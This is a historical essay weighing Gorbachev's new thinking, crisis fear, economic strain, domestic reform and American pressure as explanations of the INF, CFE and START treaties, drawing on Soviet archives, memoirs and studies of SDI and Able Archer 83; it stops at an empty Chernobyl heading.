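# Gorbachev's new thinking and crisis fear as explanations of the INF, START and CFE treaties

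## The treaties and the rival explanations

The Soviet Union signed the INF, CFE and START arms treaties between December 1987 and July 1991, in the last years of the Cold War. The INF Treaty and START were agreements with the United States on nuclear weapons. The CFE Treaty, between the members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, covered tanks, artillery and aircraft. In most of the important categories, the Soviet Union gave up more weapons than the other side. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country since March 1985, promoted what he called new thinking, the doctrine that security in the nuclear age had to be mutual and that a state should seek it by political means instead of matching every weapon its rival built. Historians still argue over how much the treaties owed to this doctrine and how much to fear of nuclear war, a weakening economy, reform at home or American pressure.

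### What the treaties covered

Arms negotiators count missiles, warheads and launchers separately, and the choice of unit changes who seems to be ahead. The missile is the vehicle, the warhead is the nuclear explosive it carries, and the launcher is the silo, truck or other equipment that fires it. The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three warheads and its predecessors carried one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the INF Treaty, so Moscow could triple its warheads without adding missiles. Range matters as much. The *INF Treaty Text* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, defines a "shorter-range" missile as one that flies between 500 and 1,000 km and an "intermediate-range" missile as one that flies further, up to 5,500 km. Strategic weapons are those that can reach the other superpower's homeland, whereas an SS-20 in the western Soviet Union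 could hit Paris but not New York.

President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required only their two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km within three years of its entry into force. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, or British and French nuclear forces, which Moscow had earlier wanted to count. Each side could also keep the warheads it removed from the missiles. Earlier nuclear treaties had relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, but this one added on-site inspection. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to verify the declared numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent post at the gates of a former missile factory.

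The argument that Moscow conceded more in the INF Treaty starts from the number of missiles eliminated, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) puts these at only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals. The count also doesn't show what each side's missiles could reach. The American Pershing II, based in West Germany, could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, while the Soviet missiles could not reach the American mainland. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head".

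Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, after more than 20 months of talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE*. The treaty covered tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and it gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each. Because the Warsaw Pact had more of these weapons, it had to give up more, and Soviet officers resented this asymmetric reduction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*, they thought NATO should at least have revised its strategy of forward defence and cut its navies, where it had the advantage.

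Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START on 31 July 1991. It reduced intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers to common limits, including 6,000 "accountable" warheads a side. The clearest Soviet concession was on the SS-18, a very heavy missile with no American counterpart. Moscow promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, according to FAS's *START* (1991).

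Estimates of the total cut under START conflict. The summary *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* gives 15 per cent for American long-range warheads and 25 per cent for Soviet ones, while the historian Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, gives about 25 per cent and about a third. But the physicist von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, starts from roughly 12,000 American and 10,000 Soviet warheads in 1985, which would make the American cut larger. Some of the conflict comes from counting "accountable" warheads. Negotiators assigned each missile and bomber a number of warheads by rule, and that number could differ from what it carried. So the claim that Moscow conceded more is weaker for START than for the other two treaties, at least if warheads are the measure.

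In Moscow the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee of a dozen or so members, decided whether to sign. The General Secretary led the party and chaired the committee. He had great influence over its agenda and over appointments, but he needed his colleagues' assent, and he depended largely on the General Staff, the military's central planning body, for expertise on weapons. Two episodes in Suri's account show how much the balance of power between him and his colleagues could vary. In December 1979 three Politburo members, the heads of the foreign ministry, the KGB and the defence ministry, pushed through the decision to invade Afghanistan. After 1985 Gorbachev used the authority of his post to cajole party conservatives into policies they disliked.

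### From the missile decision to the Soviet collapse

The events that led to the INF Treaty began on 12 December 1979, when NATO ministers met in Brussels (NATO, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels*, 1979). They adopted a "double-track" decision to station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe while offering Moscow talks that might make the deployment unnecessary. Most of the later dates below come from Suri, the Department of Defense and Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*.

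| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes the zero option: no new American missiles in Europe if Moscow scraps its intermediate-range missiles |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme for defence against ballistic missiles |
| 1 September 1983 | Soviet air defences shoot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people |
| 2–11 November 1983 | NATO rehearses nuclear release procedures in the exercise Able Archer |
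| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the INF talks as American missiles arrive in Europe |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan calls for "constructive cooperation" with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes General Secretary; arms talks resume |
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit ends without agreement |
| 28 February 1987 | Moscow offers a separate INF agreement |
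| 8 December 1987 | INF Treaty |
| 7 December 1988 | Gorbachev announces a cut of 500,000 troops at the United Nations |
| 9 November 1989 | The Berlin Wall opens |
| 19 November 1990 | CFE Treaty |
| 31 July 1991 | START |
| 19–21 August 1991 | A coup by Soviet hardliners fails |
| 25 December 1991 | The Soviet flag comes down over the Kremlin |

### Five explanations

Suri's article surveys the literature on the end of the Cold War, including works that defend each main position.

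Crisis fear is a dread of nuclear war that grows with dangerous events until leaders accept arms limits. The best-known version is Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), which argues that the alarms of 1983 turned Reagan from confrontation to conciliation. This argument is difficult to apply here because it is about the American president, and the concessions that need explaining are mostly Soviet. Fischer has also qualified it since. Her chapter in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues portrays Reagan as having wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along.

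Other scholars argue that the Soviet leadership retreated because it could no longer afford to compete. Suri draws on a 2000–01 article by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, which showed that Soviet growth had been falling since the 1970s and that the country was behind in computers and microelectronics.

Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), emphasises Gorbachev's beliefs. In his account, Gorbachev replaced class struggle with the shared interests of humanity as the basis of foreign policy. Reagan also had convictions of his own. His adviser Martin Anderson recalled that Reagan was horrified to learn, on a 1979 visit to the American air defence headquarters, that the country could not stop even an enemy missile launched by accident.

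The domestic reform argument sounds similar, but in it the treaties are a means to reform. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) follows a generation of Soviet researchers and officials who had been thinking about change since Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and who needed a patron at the top. Gorbachev came to power chiefly interested in agriculture and the economy, and concluded that he could not repair either while the Cold War drained money and justified repression. A leader in that position would want arms agreements even if he had no strong feelings about nuclear weapons.

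Peter Schweizer in *Victory* (1994) and Jay Winik in *On the Brink* (1996) credit American pressure, arguing that Reagan's military build-up and SDI left Moscow no choice. Suri calls both books exaggerated and denies that Reagan had any plan to end the Cold War. That denial may be slightly too strong. A directive that Reagan approved on 17 January 1983 set out a policy of military strength, pressure inside the Soviet Union and negotiation, with Moscow to "take the first step". However, it contained no prediction of the events of 1989.

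Each account, taken by itself as the main cause, leads to different expectations about the record.

| Main cause | When concessions come | Who makes them | Who resists | What goes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis fear | Soon after a scare | Leaders who lived through it, on both sides | Officials who think the danger overblown | Fast missiles that leave minutes to decide |
| Economic strain | As growth falls, whoever is in power | Any leadership that sees the accounts | Ministries and factories that live on military orders | The most expensive forces, such as troops and tanks |
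| Leaders' convictions | After a believer takes office | The leader and a few aides, over the experts' heads | Professional soldiers and diplomats | Nuclear weapons, even cheap and useful ones |
| Domestic reform | In step with the reform programme | The reformers' coalition | The opponents of reform at home | Whatever buys calm abroad and frees resources |
| American pressure | When American programmes bite | Soviet leaders of any outlook, on American terms | The Soviet military, until it judges the race lost | Weapons that face new American ones |

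The timeline alone is unlikely to settle which explanation is right. The INF missiles went first, which is hard to explain on economic grounds alone, because they were only a few per cent of the nuclear arsenal and cost far less to keep than the army in Eastern Europe. But this order is consistent with both crisis fear and American pressure, since the Pershing II was both the most frightening American weapon in Europe and Washington's best bargaining chip.

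Both explanations have trouble with timing. Fear and pressure were near their height in late 1983, yet the Soviets left the talks, and there were no INF negotiations in 1984. Suri blames the delay on the illness of two successive General Secretaries, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko. This is plausible, but it implies that the man in office mattered. The gap in Brown's account is smaller. Gorbachev had been in power for almost two years before he offered the INF agreement separately. Until then Moscow had mostly held to "the package", its demand that intermediate-range, strategic and space weapons be settled only together.

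### Triggers and conditions

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "cause" in different senses. Suppose a barn roof collapses after a night of heavy snow, and its beams had been rotting for years. The snow was the trigger, the event that set off the collapse at that moment. The rot was an enabling condition, which made the collapse possible but could have gone on for another decade without one. If sound beams would have held that night, the rot was also a necessary cause. It was not a sufficient cause, one that guarantees the result by itself, because the same rotten roof had stood all summer. The snow was not sufficient either if sounder barns next door survived it. Someone who blames the beams and someone who blames the snow are both right, and they disagree only if one of them says the other's cause made no difference.

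Suri explains the end of the Cold War using a picture of concentric circles, which he borrows from James Joll, a historian who wrote on the origins of the First World War. The innermost circle is the crisis of 1983, which made leaders on both sides look for a way out. The next circle contains the slow changes in Soviet ideas and institutions that supplied the policies they turned to. Suri calls the long-term change in Soviet outlook necessary. The outermost circle contains the choices of Gorbachev, Reagan and others from the mid-1980s on. Suri finds that no single decision or variable ended the Cold War.

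The consensus is partly a product of the method, as Suri half admits when he writes that the circles bring out agreement more than difference. Calling 1983 the trigger is also the boldest step in the scheme. His best evidence for a change of heart comes from Reagan's memoirs, and in 2002 he could find no detailed study of how Soviet leaders had responded to SDI. Because 1983 led to a concession only after more than three years and a change of leader, it looks more like another enabling condition than a trigger.

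Several of the explanations can be true at once, sometimes of the same person. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in their chapter of the 2021 volume, describe a Gorbachev who thought the arms race was both dangerous for humanity and ruinous for the Soviet economy. That judgement combines fear, economic strain and conviction. The causes may also reinforce one another, since a failing economy makes new ideas attractive, and a leader with new ideas may decide that a burden his predecessors carried is unbearable.

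These causes need not have mattered equally. One way to weigh them is to ask what another leader would have done in the same circumstances. Gorbachev's colleague Yegor Ligachev faced the same economy and the same American weapons but argued for much less radical change, which suggests that neither economic strain nor American military pressure was sufficient, though either may still have been necessary. Blanton, writing about 1989, repeats the historian Timothy Garton Ash's warning against "retrospective determinism", the assumption that what happened had to happen.

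The mix of new thinking and crisis fear may also differ from treaty to treaty. The reference article *CFE Treaty* judges that the 1990 agreement would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. By then the Soviet Union had lost control of Eastern Europe, so giving up tanks there was a different concession from giving up the SS-20s in 1987, when the Warsaw Pact was intact and nobody was forcing the missiles out.

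## What the Soviet archives and memoirs can show

To choose between these explanations, historians need to know what Soviet leaders thought and when they made up their minds. Most of the evidence comes from a few collections of papers, notes and interviews, and much of it comes from participants who had a stake in how the events were told.

### The main collections

The best-known diary is by Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's chief foreign policy aide from 1986 to 1991. According to the National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary 1972*, he started keeping it systematically in 1972, when he was deputy head of the Communist Party's International Department. He wrote about the Politburo meetings he attended and the country house where experts drafted the leaders' speeches. In 2004 he gave the originals to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University,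 so that Russian politics could not cut off access to them.

Chernyaev also took notes during Politburo sessions, as did two of Gorbachev's other close aides, Vadim Medvedev and Georgy Shakhnazarov. The Gorbachev Foundation (2006) published their notes as a book. The notes record what the aides chose to write down, though catalogues sometimes label them as minutes. Pikhoia's *Minutes of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1986), on the Chernobyl nuclear accident, is a set of Chernyaev's notes. Transcripts, which exist for some sessions, can include exchanges that an aide might have left out. In the transcript for 25 September 1986, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, Gorbachev asks about people serving sentences for crimes that the West called political, and the head of the KGB answers that there are 240.

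Records of summit talks depend on which interpreters and note-takers were present. On 10 December 1987 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, talked in a limousine with no American interpreter or note-taker. Gorbachev's interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, wrote up the conversation afterwards. According to the National Security Archive (2019), his text appeared in the Russian edition of Gorbachev's memoirs but not in the English one.

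Vitalii Kataev was a missile engineer who joined the party's defence industry department in 1974. He helped to organise the Five, the interagency body that prepared Soviet arms control positions. It brought together the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Military-Industrial Commission and the party's Central Committee. Its senior, Politburo-level form was called the Big Five. Kataev kept notebooks and copies of official documents, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired 20 boxes of them in 2002. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists directives to negotiators, position papers for the Reykjavik summit and a chart of the January 1986 nuclear abolition plan that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, presented.

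The American defence contractor BDM interviewed retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials. John Hines, who directed the study, began the interviews in 1990. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) explains that he asked everyone the same questions where he could, and tried to see people separately so that they would not repeat each other's answers. This was difficult at first because many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in large groups. He interviewed some of them repeatedly over several years. Akhromeyev gave two interviews, the second six months before he killed himself in 1991.

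Hines argues that historians can learn from documents what happened but rarely why, whereas they can question a living witness. The witnesses did not always agree, however. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, cite conflicting accounts of the "Dead Hand", a system for launching missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. General Andrian Danilevich, the most forthcoming of the interviewees, said the Soviet Union had studied such a system and abandoned it as too dangerous, while several others said it had gone into service. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, also doubted one of its main conclusions, that the arms industry had more influence than the military over how many missiles the country built.

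Two features of the BDM interviews limit their use here. Kataev helped arrange several of the important ones, so agreement between the interviews and his papers is not fully independent confirmation. The questions also covered 1965 to 1985, so the answers are evidence about the system Gorbachev inherited, not about his decisions.

Historians have also brought veterans of both sides together to discuss events with the documents in front of them. Burr and Savranskaya list two such meetings, one on the Carter and Brezhnev years at the Musgrove plantation in Georgia in 1994, and one in Stockholm in 2006. At a separate Musgrove conference, on the events of 1989, Jack Matlock, the former American ambassador in Moscow, recalled deciding that Gorbachev's reforms were fundamental and more than a tactic when he read the proposals for a party conference in *Pravda* of 27 May 1988. *Document No. 26*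 sets this recollection beside Chernyaev's notes of a Politburo session on 20 June about what Gorbachev would tell that conference. The notes support Matlock's judgement of the reforms, though they cannot confirm when he reached it.

### What remains closed

Hines repeatedly tried and failed to see Central Committee and Defence Ministry files dated after 1960. In 1995 he reported that almost everything later than 1963 was inaccessible. The Bukovsky Archive (2018) describes a Russian decree that closed all documents dated after 1981, everything in the "Special File" class, and post-1961 papers of the KGB and military intelligence, as well as those on the party's defence industry department. Vladimir Bukovsky, a former dissident, briefly got past these rules because the government needed him as a witness in the trial of the Communist Party.

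Some papers in the closed categories have become available by other routes, including Kataev's copies. The largest gap is the archive of the General Staff. None of the collections described here comes from its files, so historians know the military's advice mainly from civilians' notes and retired officers' recollections. Any record of whether the General Staff's planners told Gorbachev in 1986 that they could do without the SS-20 is probably in that archive.

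### Witnesses with a stake

The National Security Archive (2011) calls Chernyaev a leading architect of new thinking. His diary is therefore very good evidence that people around Gorbachev believed in the doctrine, but weaker evidence that the doctrine mattered more than money or fear. The aides' notes have a similar problem, because Gorbachev plainly hoped that publishing them as a book would correct the record in his favour. When he launched it in 2006, he complained about the "myths" about his reforms.

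Memoirs are harder to use, because most were written after the Soviet Union collapsed, when many readers wanted to know whom to blame. Reformers had reason to describe the treaties as a free and wise choice, while generals and party conservatives had reason to say that others had given the weapons away. Later accounts can differ greatly from the records. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to offer a separate INF agreement. According to the National Security Archive, every member who spoke was in favour, including Yegor Ligachev and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov. Both men later criticised the treaty for conceding too much, and those statements alone would suggest that they had opposed it from the start.

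Notes made on the day have their own weakness, since speakers in the Politburo were trying to win an argument. In April 1987 Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that he would include shorter-range missiles in the treaty. Two days later he described the conversation to the Politburo as "good but empty". The concession does not appear in the notes, so either he held it back or the note-taker left it out. He announced it to his colleagues on 9 July, after NATO had adopted a matching position, and presented it as a blow to the Pershing missiles in West Germany. The notes can also miss the real discussion, because members often settled matters beforehand in the Walnut Room, next to the meeting hall. The Archive's editors think they probably did so on 26 February.

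### The Soviet response to SDI

Moscow's reaction to SDI is a good test of these sources, because the argument that American pressure produced the treaties depends heavily on the claim that Moscow made concessions to escape a race in missile defence. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, writers on the programme had relied almost exclusively on American sources. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig used the Kataev papers instead in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017).

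He found little Soviet reaction to SDI at first. Kataev's notes cover about 20 meetings of the Military-Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983, the months after Reagan's speech, and none dealt with anything connected to SDI. When Moscow agreed in November 1984 to resume arms talks, its positions had hardly changed since 1983. A commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had judged that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

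The arms industry was more enthusiastic because it saw a chance to get money for its own projects. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two large research programmes, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for defences and anti-satellite weapons in space. The programmes were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a missile defence, but they did not commit it to deploying one. Most of the projects were older than SDI. A laser weapon called Skif dated from 1976, and SK-1000 included almost every Soviet rocket and satellite programme of the time, even the Mir space station. Podvig suspects that the ministries bundled the projects together to protect their budgets.

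The Skif project shows how priorities changed. In 1985 the leadership ordered engineers to hurry a test spacecraft into orbit. By February 1987, after SDI had dominated the Reykjavik summit, officials had cancelled the onboard experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo allowed the launch in May only at the last moment, and a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

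By then the Soviet Union had turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American missile defence. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and industry to speed up this work. The resulting plans went to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. One programme, Protivodeystviye, included missiles with a shorter powered flight, missiles that spun so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, and decoys. Engineers also studied an SS-18 with eight separate second stages, which would have given the defence eight targets to hit early in the flight instead of one. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, was for attacking the defence's satellites. Soviet officials estimated its cost at about 5 per cent of D-20's and less than 1 per cent of SK-1000's.

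Podvig concludes that SDI hindered arms control. It strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted to keep building, and the leadership felt safe reducing its missiles only once it knew it could overcome a defence cheaply. He finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response, added much to the burden on the economy. He also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judges the scale of the effort mainly by what the Soviet Union tested and deployed. The 5 per cent estimate may be just as unreliable.

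The dates do not entirely fit his account either. The Politburo gave up the package on 26 February 1987, about five months before the Defence Council saw the countermeasures. Soviet planners had already begun to think about the problem, and a memo from 27 January discussed what would happen if both sides halved their strategic forces and the United States then left all the treaties. But Podvig's study does not show that the Politburo had this in mind when it voted.

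The day before the Politburo session that made the February decision, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum in favour of separating the INF missiles from the rest of the package. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, that Reagan had less than two years left in office, and that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests and needed a new initiative to protect its image in Europe. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made much the same arguments to the Politburo. The National Security Archive notes with some surprise that Yakovlev did not base his case on SDI or on Soviet security. This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that SDI forced the INF concession, since Moscow stopped asking for limits on SDI in return for the missiles and got none.

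### The case for SDI

Someone who credits SDI could accept nearly all of these facts and still argue that Gorbachev feared a future arms race, whatever the Soviet Union had spent on the current one. Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, collects much of the evidence for this view but concludes that SDI was a secondary factor. On 4 October 1986 Gorbachev told the officials preparing for Reykjavik that the country would lose the next round of the arms race because it was already "at the limit of our capability". Four days later he warned the Politburo that a new round, with weapons in space, would wear out the economy. Lazzari also cites an account by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov in which the Big Five agreed unanimously in 1985 that SDI was the first priority in negotiations.

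Podvig's own findings support this case. He writes that the political leaders were not confident that they could hold back their arms industry, which wanted to match the American programme. If so, SDI threatened Gorbachev with an expensive Soviet programme as well as an American one, and an agreement would have protected him from both. The small amount spent so far on the programmes of 1985 therefore hardly weakens the argument. Cheap countermeasures don't refute it either, because the Politburo called for a coordinated effort on them only after Reykjavik.

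This is a good argument that SDI made Gorbachev keener to stop the arms race, but a weaker one that it led him to make concessions. He would have given the warnings of October 1986 to persuade reluctant colleagues whether or not he believed them, and in them he named Trident and Minuteman missiles as well as weapons in space. Lazzari's reading that the arms race meant "in large part" SDI is stronger than Gorbachev's words support. The fear of SDI also produced deadlock at Reykjavik. Chernyaev had advised Gorbachev to separate SDI from the reduction of strategic weapons, but Gorbachev kept the two linked. Lazzari thinks this was probably part of a bargain with the defence ministry.

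Lazzari's view that Gorbachev would have sought an INF agreement even without SDI is convincing, given how much Gorbachev disliked the Pershing II. The question is more open for START. Podvig's explanation fits the dates better there, because the leadership had approved the countermeasures by the Washington summit of December 1987, when, in his account, Moscow effectively stopped treating SDI as an obstacle.

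### Ranking the sources

The Kataev papers are the best source for the order of events, because officials dated and used these documents at the time. They are much less useful for the Politburo's motives. In the notebooks that Podvig read, the idea of moving money from weapons to civilian needs became prominent only around 1988, but Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the arms race was exhausting the economy. Both records may be accurate, since officials who oversaw weapons factories had little reason to raise the subject. A historian who relied only on the notebooks would date the concern about two years too late.

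The table ranks the sources by how much they can prove about the top leaders' motives. Even the diary, which ranks first, mostly records what Gorbachev said to the diarist, who agreed with him.

| Rank | Source | Evidence of motive | Evidence of sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chernyaev's diary, and private memoranda such as Yakovlev's | Reasons that Gorbachev and his advisers gave each other before a decision | Good for drafts and conversations |
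| 2 | Aides' notes of Politburo meetings | Reasons that leaders gave to colleagues whose assent they needed | Good for formal decisions, poor for deals made beforehand |
| 3 | Conferences of veterans | Remembered reasons, which other participants and documents can challenge | Only as good as the documents on the table |
| 4 | BDM interviews | The outlook of officers and weapons designers before Gorbachev | Weak, because memories of dates and details conflict |
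| 5 | Memoirs | Reasons that the author wants readers to believe | Weak without a document to match |
| 6 | Kataev papers | What ministries wanted, and seldom why the Politburo agreed | The best source for weapons programmes and negotiating directives |
| 7 | Summit transcripts | What each leader wanted the other to think | The best source for when one side made an offer |

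## Fear of nuclear war from 1983 to Chernobyl

The best case for crisis fear is based on two shocks, the war scare of 1983 and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In September 1983 Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, and a few weeks later a Soviet satellite falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles. In November NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, and the first Pershing II missiles reached Europe less than two weeks afterwards. By January 1984 Reagan was calling for dialogue. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik less than six months later, and ten months after the accident he offered a separate INF agreement. That agreement removed the American missiles that gave Soviet leaders the least time to decide how to respond to an attack.

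Hardly anyone disputes that these events happened, but scholars disagree about whether they frightened Soviet leaders and whether fear made those leaders more willing to give up weapons.

### How alarmed Moscow was in 1983

Able Archer 83 was the last part of an annual series of NATO exercises. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, following a script in which Soviet forces crossed into West Germany with chemical weapons and NATO eventually answered with an all-out nuclear attack. Some historians think Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Their main source is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. He linked it to RYaN, a Soviet project for detecting preparations for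 a surprise nuclear attack from many small signs, such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and museums moving their treasures.

Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents to argue that no such scare took place. He found that RYaN was still a research project on using computers to weigh signs of an attack, and that its planners did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" were still to come. East German officers knew NATO's script for the exercise in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner went down, but its first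 two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. When the satellite raised its false alarm on 26 September, the watch officer dismissed it and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which suggests that they did not expect an attack.

Most of the evidence on the other side is American, and the National Security Archive (2025) has collected much of it. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, wrote in a 1989 memorandum that the Soviet 4th Air Army had issued an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The memorandum prompted an inquiry by a presidential advisory board, which interviewed more than 75 people and had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. The State Department published the memorandum in its official history in February 2021, some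 months after Miles's article, but has since deleted it.

Miles objects that what Western officials believed about Soviet fear cannot prove that the fear existed. That is true of the advisory board's opinions, but Perroots cited signals intelligence about an air army's orders, which is better evidence. Miles also stresses that the Warsaw Pact lifted its alert on 9 November, the day he says the scenario turned nuclear. But elsewhere in the article he dates the nuclear phase to 7–11 November, which weakens this argument because the alert would then have overlapped with about two days of simulated nuclear war.

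Some Soviet air units may therefore have been closer to war than Miles allows. This matters a great deal for the history of nuclear accidents but much less for the history of the treaties. Gorbachev, a Politburo member in 1983, later said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention, and Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said that it had not come to his. If the alarm stayed inside the armed forces, it could have started a war, but it could not have persuaded the Politburo that treaties were needed.

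A more general anxiety about war is easier to document. In June 1983 Yuri Andropov, then General Secretary, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war could come through miscalculation. General Danilevich, the frankest of the BDM interviewees, remembered a "period of great tension" but denied that there had been a war scare. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan had raised fears of an accidental nuclear war, though not of an American surprise attack. Miles, who cites all three, disputes the story of a near miss in November but does not dispute that these years were tense.

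### The Pershing II

Soviet fear of the Pershing II is also well documented. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, called the new American missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Soviet officials and Western peace movements said that a Pershing II would take 5 to 8 minutes to arrive, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20, according to Gassert and colleagues. Soviet satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning of a missile from the United States. A Pershing II would therefore have left a Soviet leader less time to decide, and almost none if the Soviet estimate was right.

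Viktor Mizin, who worked on the INF Treaty as a Soviet diplomat, cited the figure of eight minutes in explaining the treaty to Berg in the interview *There was an outpouring of respect for us then, but not today*. He said that Andropov had been "terrified of a surprise nuclear attack", and that after those years it became clear that Moscow had to look for compromises. Mizin was in his early thirties and based in Geneva, so he is a good source on what the delegation believed but a poor one on Andropov's state of mind. Andropov himself, while still head of the KGB, told the head of the East German secret police in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

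The historian Vladislav Zubok, writing in Boston Review, describes a more direct link between the missile and the treaty. In the summer of 1986, a group of Soviet military experts reported on the danger of the American missiles in Europe and proposed talks on scrapping both the Pershings and the SS-20s. The military establishment objected, so the experts asked for political support, which Gorbachev promised. One observer later said that practical work on nuclear reductions began at this point.

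This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for crisis fear, but it supports the argument from American pressure equally well. It also does not explain the timing. By the summer of 1986 the missiles had been arriving for two and a half years and their flight time had not changed, but the report now went to a different leader.

### The effect on Reagan

The evidence that 1983 changed a leader's mind is stronger for Reagan than for any Soviet leader. On 10 October Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about the nuclear destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that "we ought to tell them" nobody in Washington intended to attack. The next day a small group of officials discussed the need for a speech on policy towards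 Moscow. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Jack Matlock, then the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, began drafting it that month. He expected Reagan to deliver it in December, but the White House postponed it to 16 January 1984.

Reagan's speech became known as the "Ivan and Anya" speech, after a Soviet couple he imagined meeting an American couple. According to Learning on Screen's *Ronald Reagan address on US-Soviet relations* (1984), he complained that over ten years the Soviet Union had spent twice as large a share of its output on the military as the United States had, but he also called for a serious and constructive dialogue and described 1984 as a year of opportunities for peace.

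Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, remembered him as less sympathetic. In a 1988 memorandum reproduced by the National Security Archive, McFarlane recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that he should ignore them in either case. The diary is the better source because Reagan wrote it privately and that same week, but the entry does not mention Able Archer. It therefore shows that he thought the Soviets were afraid of an attack, but not what had convinced him.

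Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, points out that Reagan's belief could matter even if it was mistaken. Presidents often draw lessons from crises they have misunderstood. Torigian's example is Richard Nixon, who wrongly thought that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. On this view, Able Archer could have helped to end the Cold War even if it frightened no one in the Politburo.

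But Reagan's aims were older than the scare. Von Hippel notes that he told radio listeners in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war and that no country should ever fight one. In the March 1983 speech in which he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. He had publicly proposed the zero option for intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, two years before Able Archer, and the Soviet Union eventually accepted something close to it. The events of 1983 may have made his tone friendlier, and so made him easier for Gorbachev to deal with, but they did not give Moscow much better terms.

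### Chernobyl

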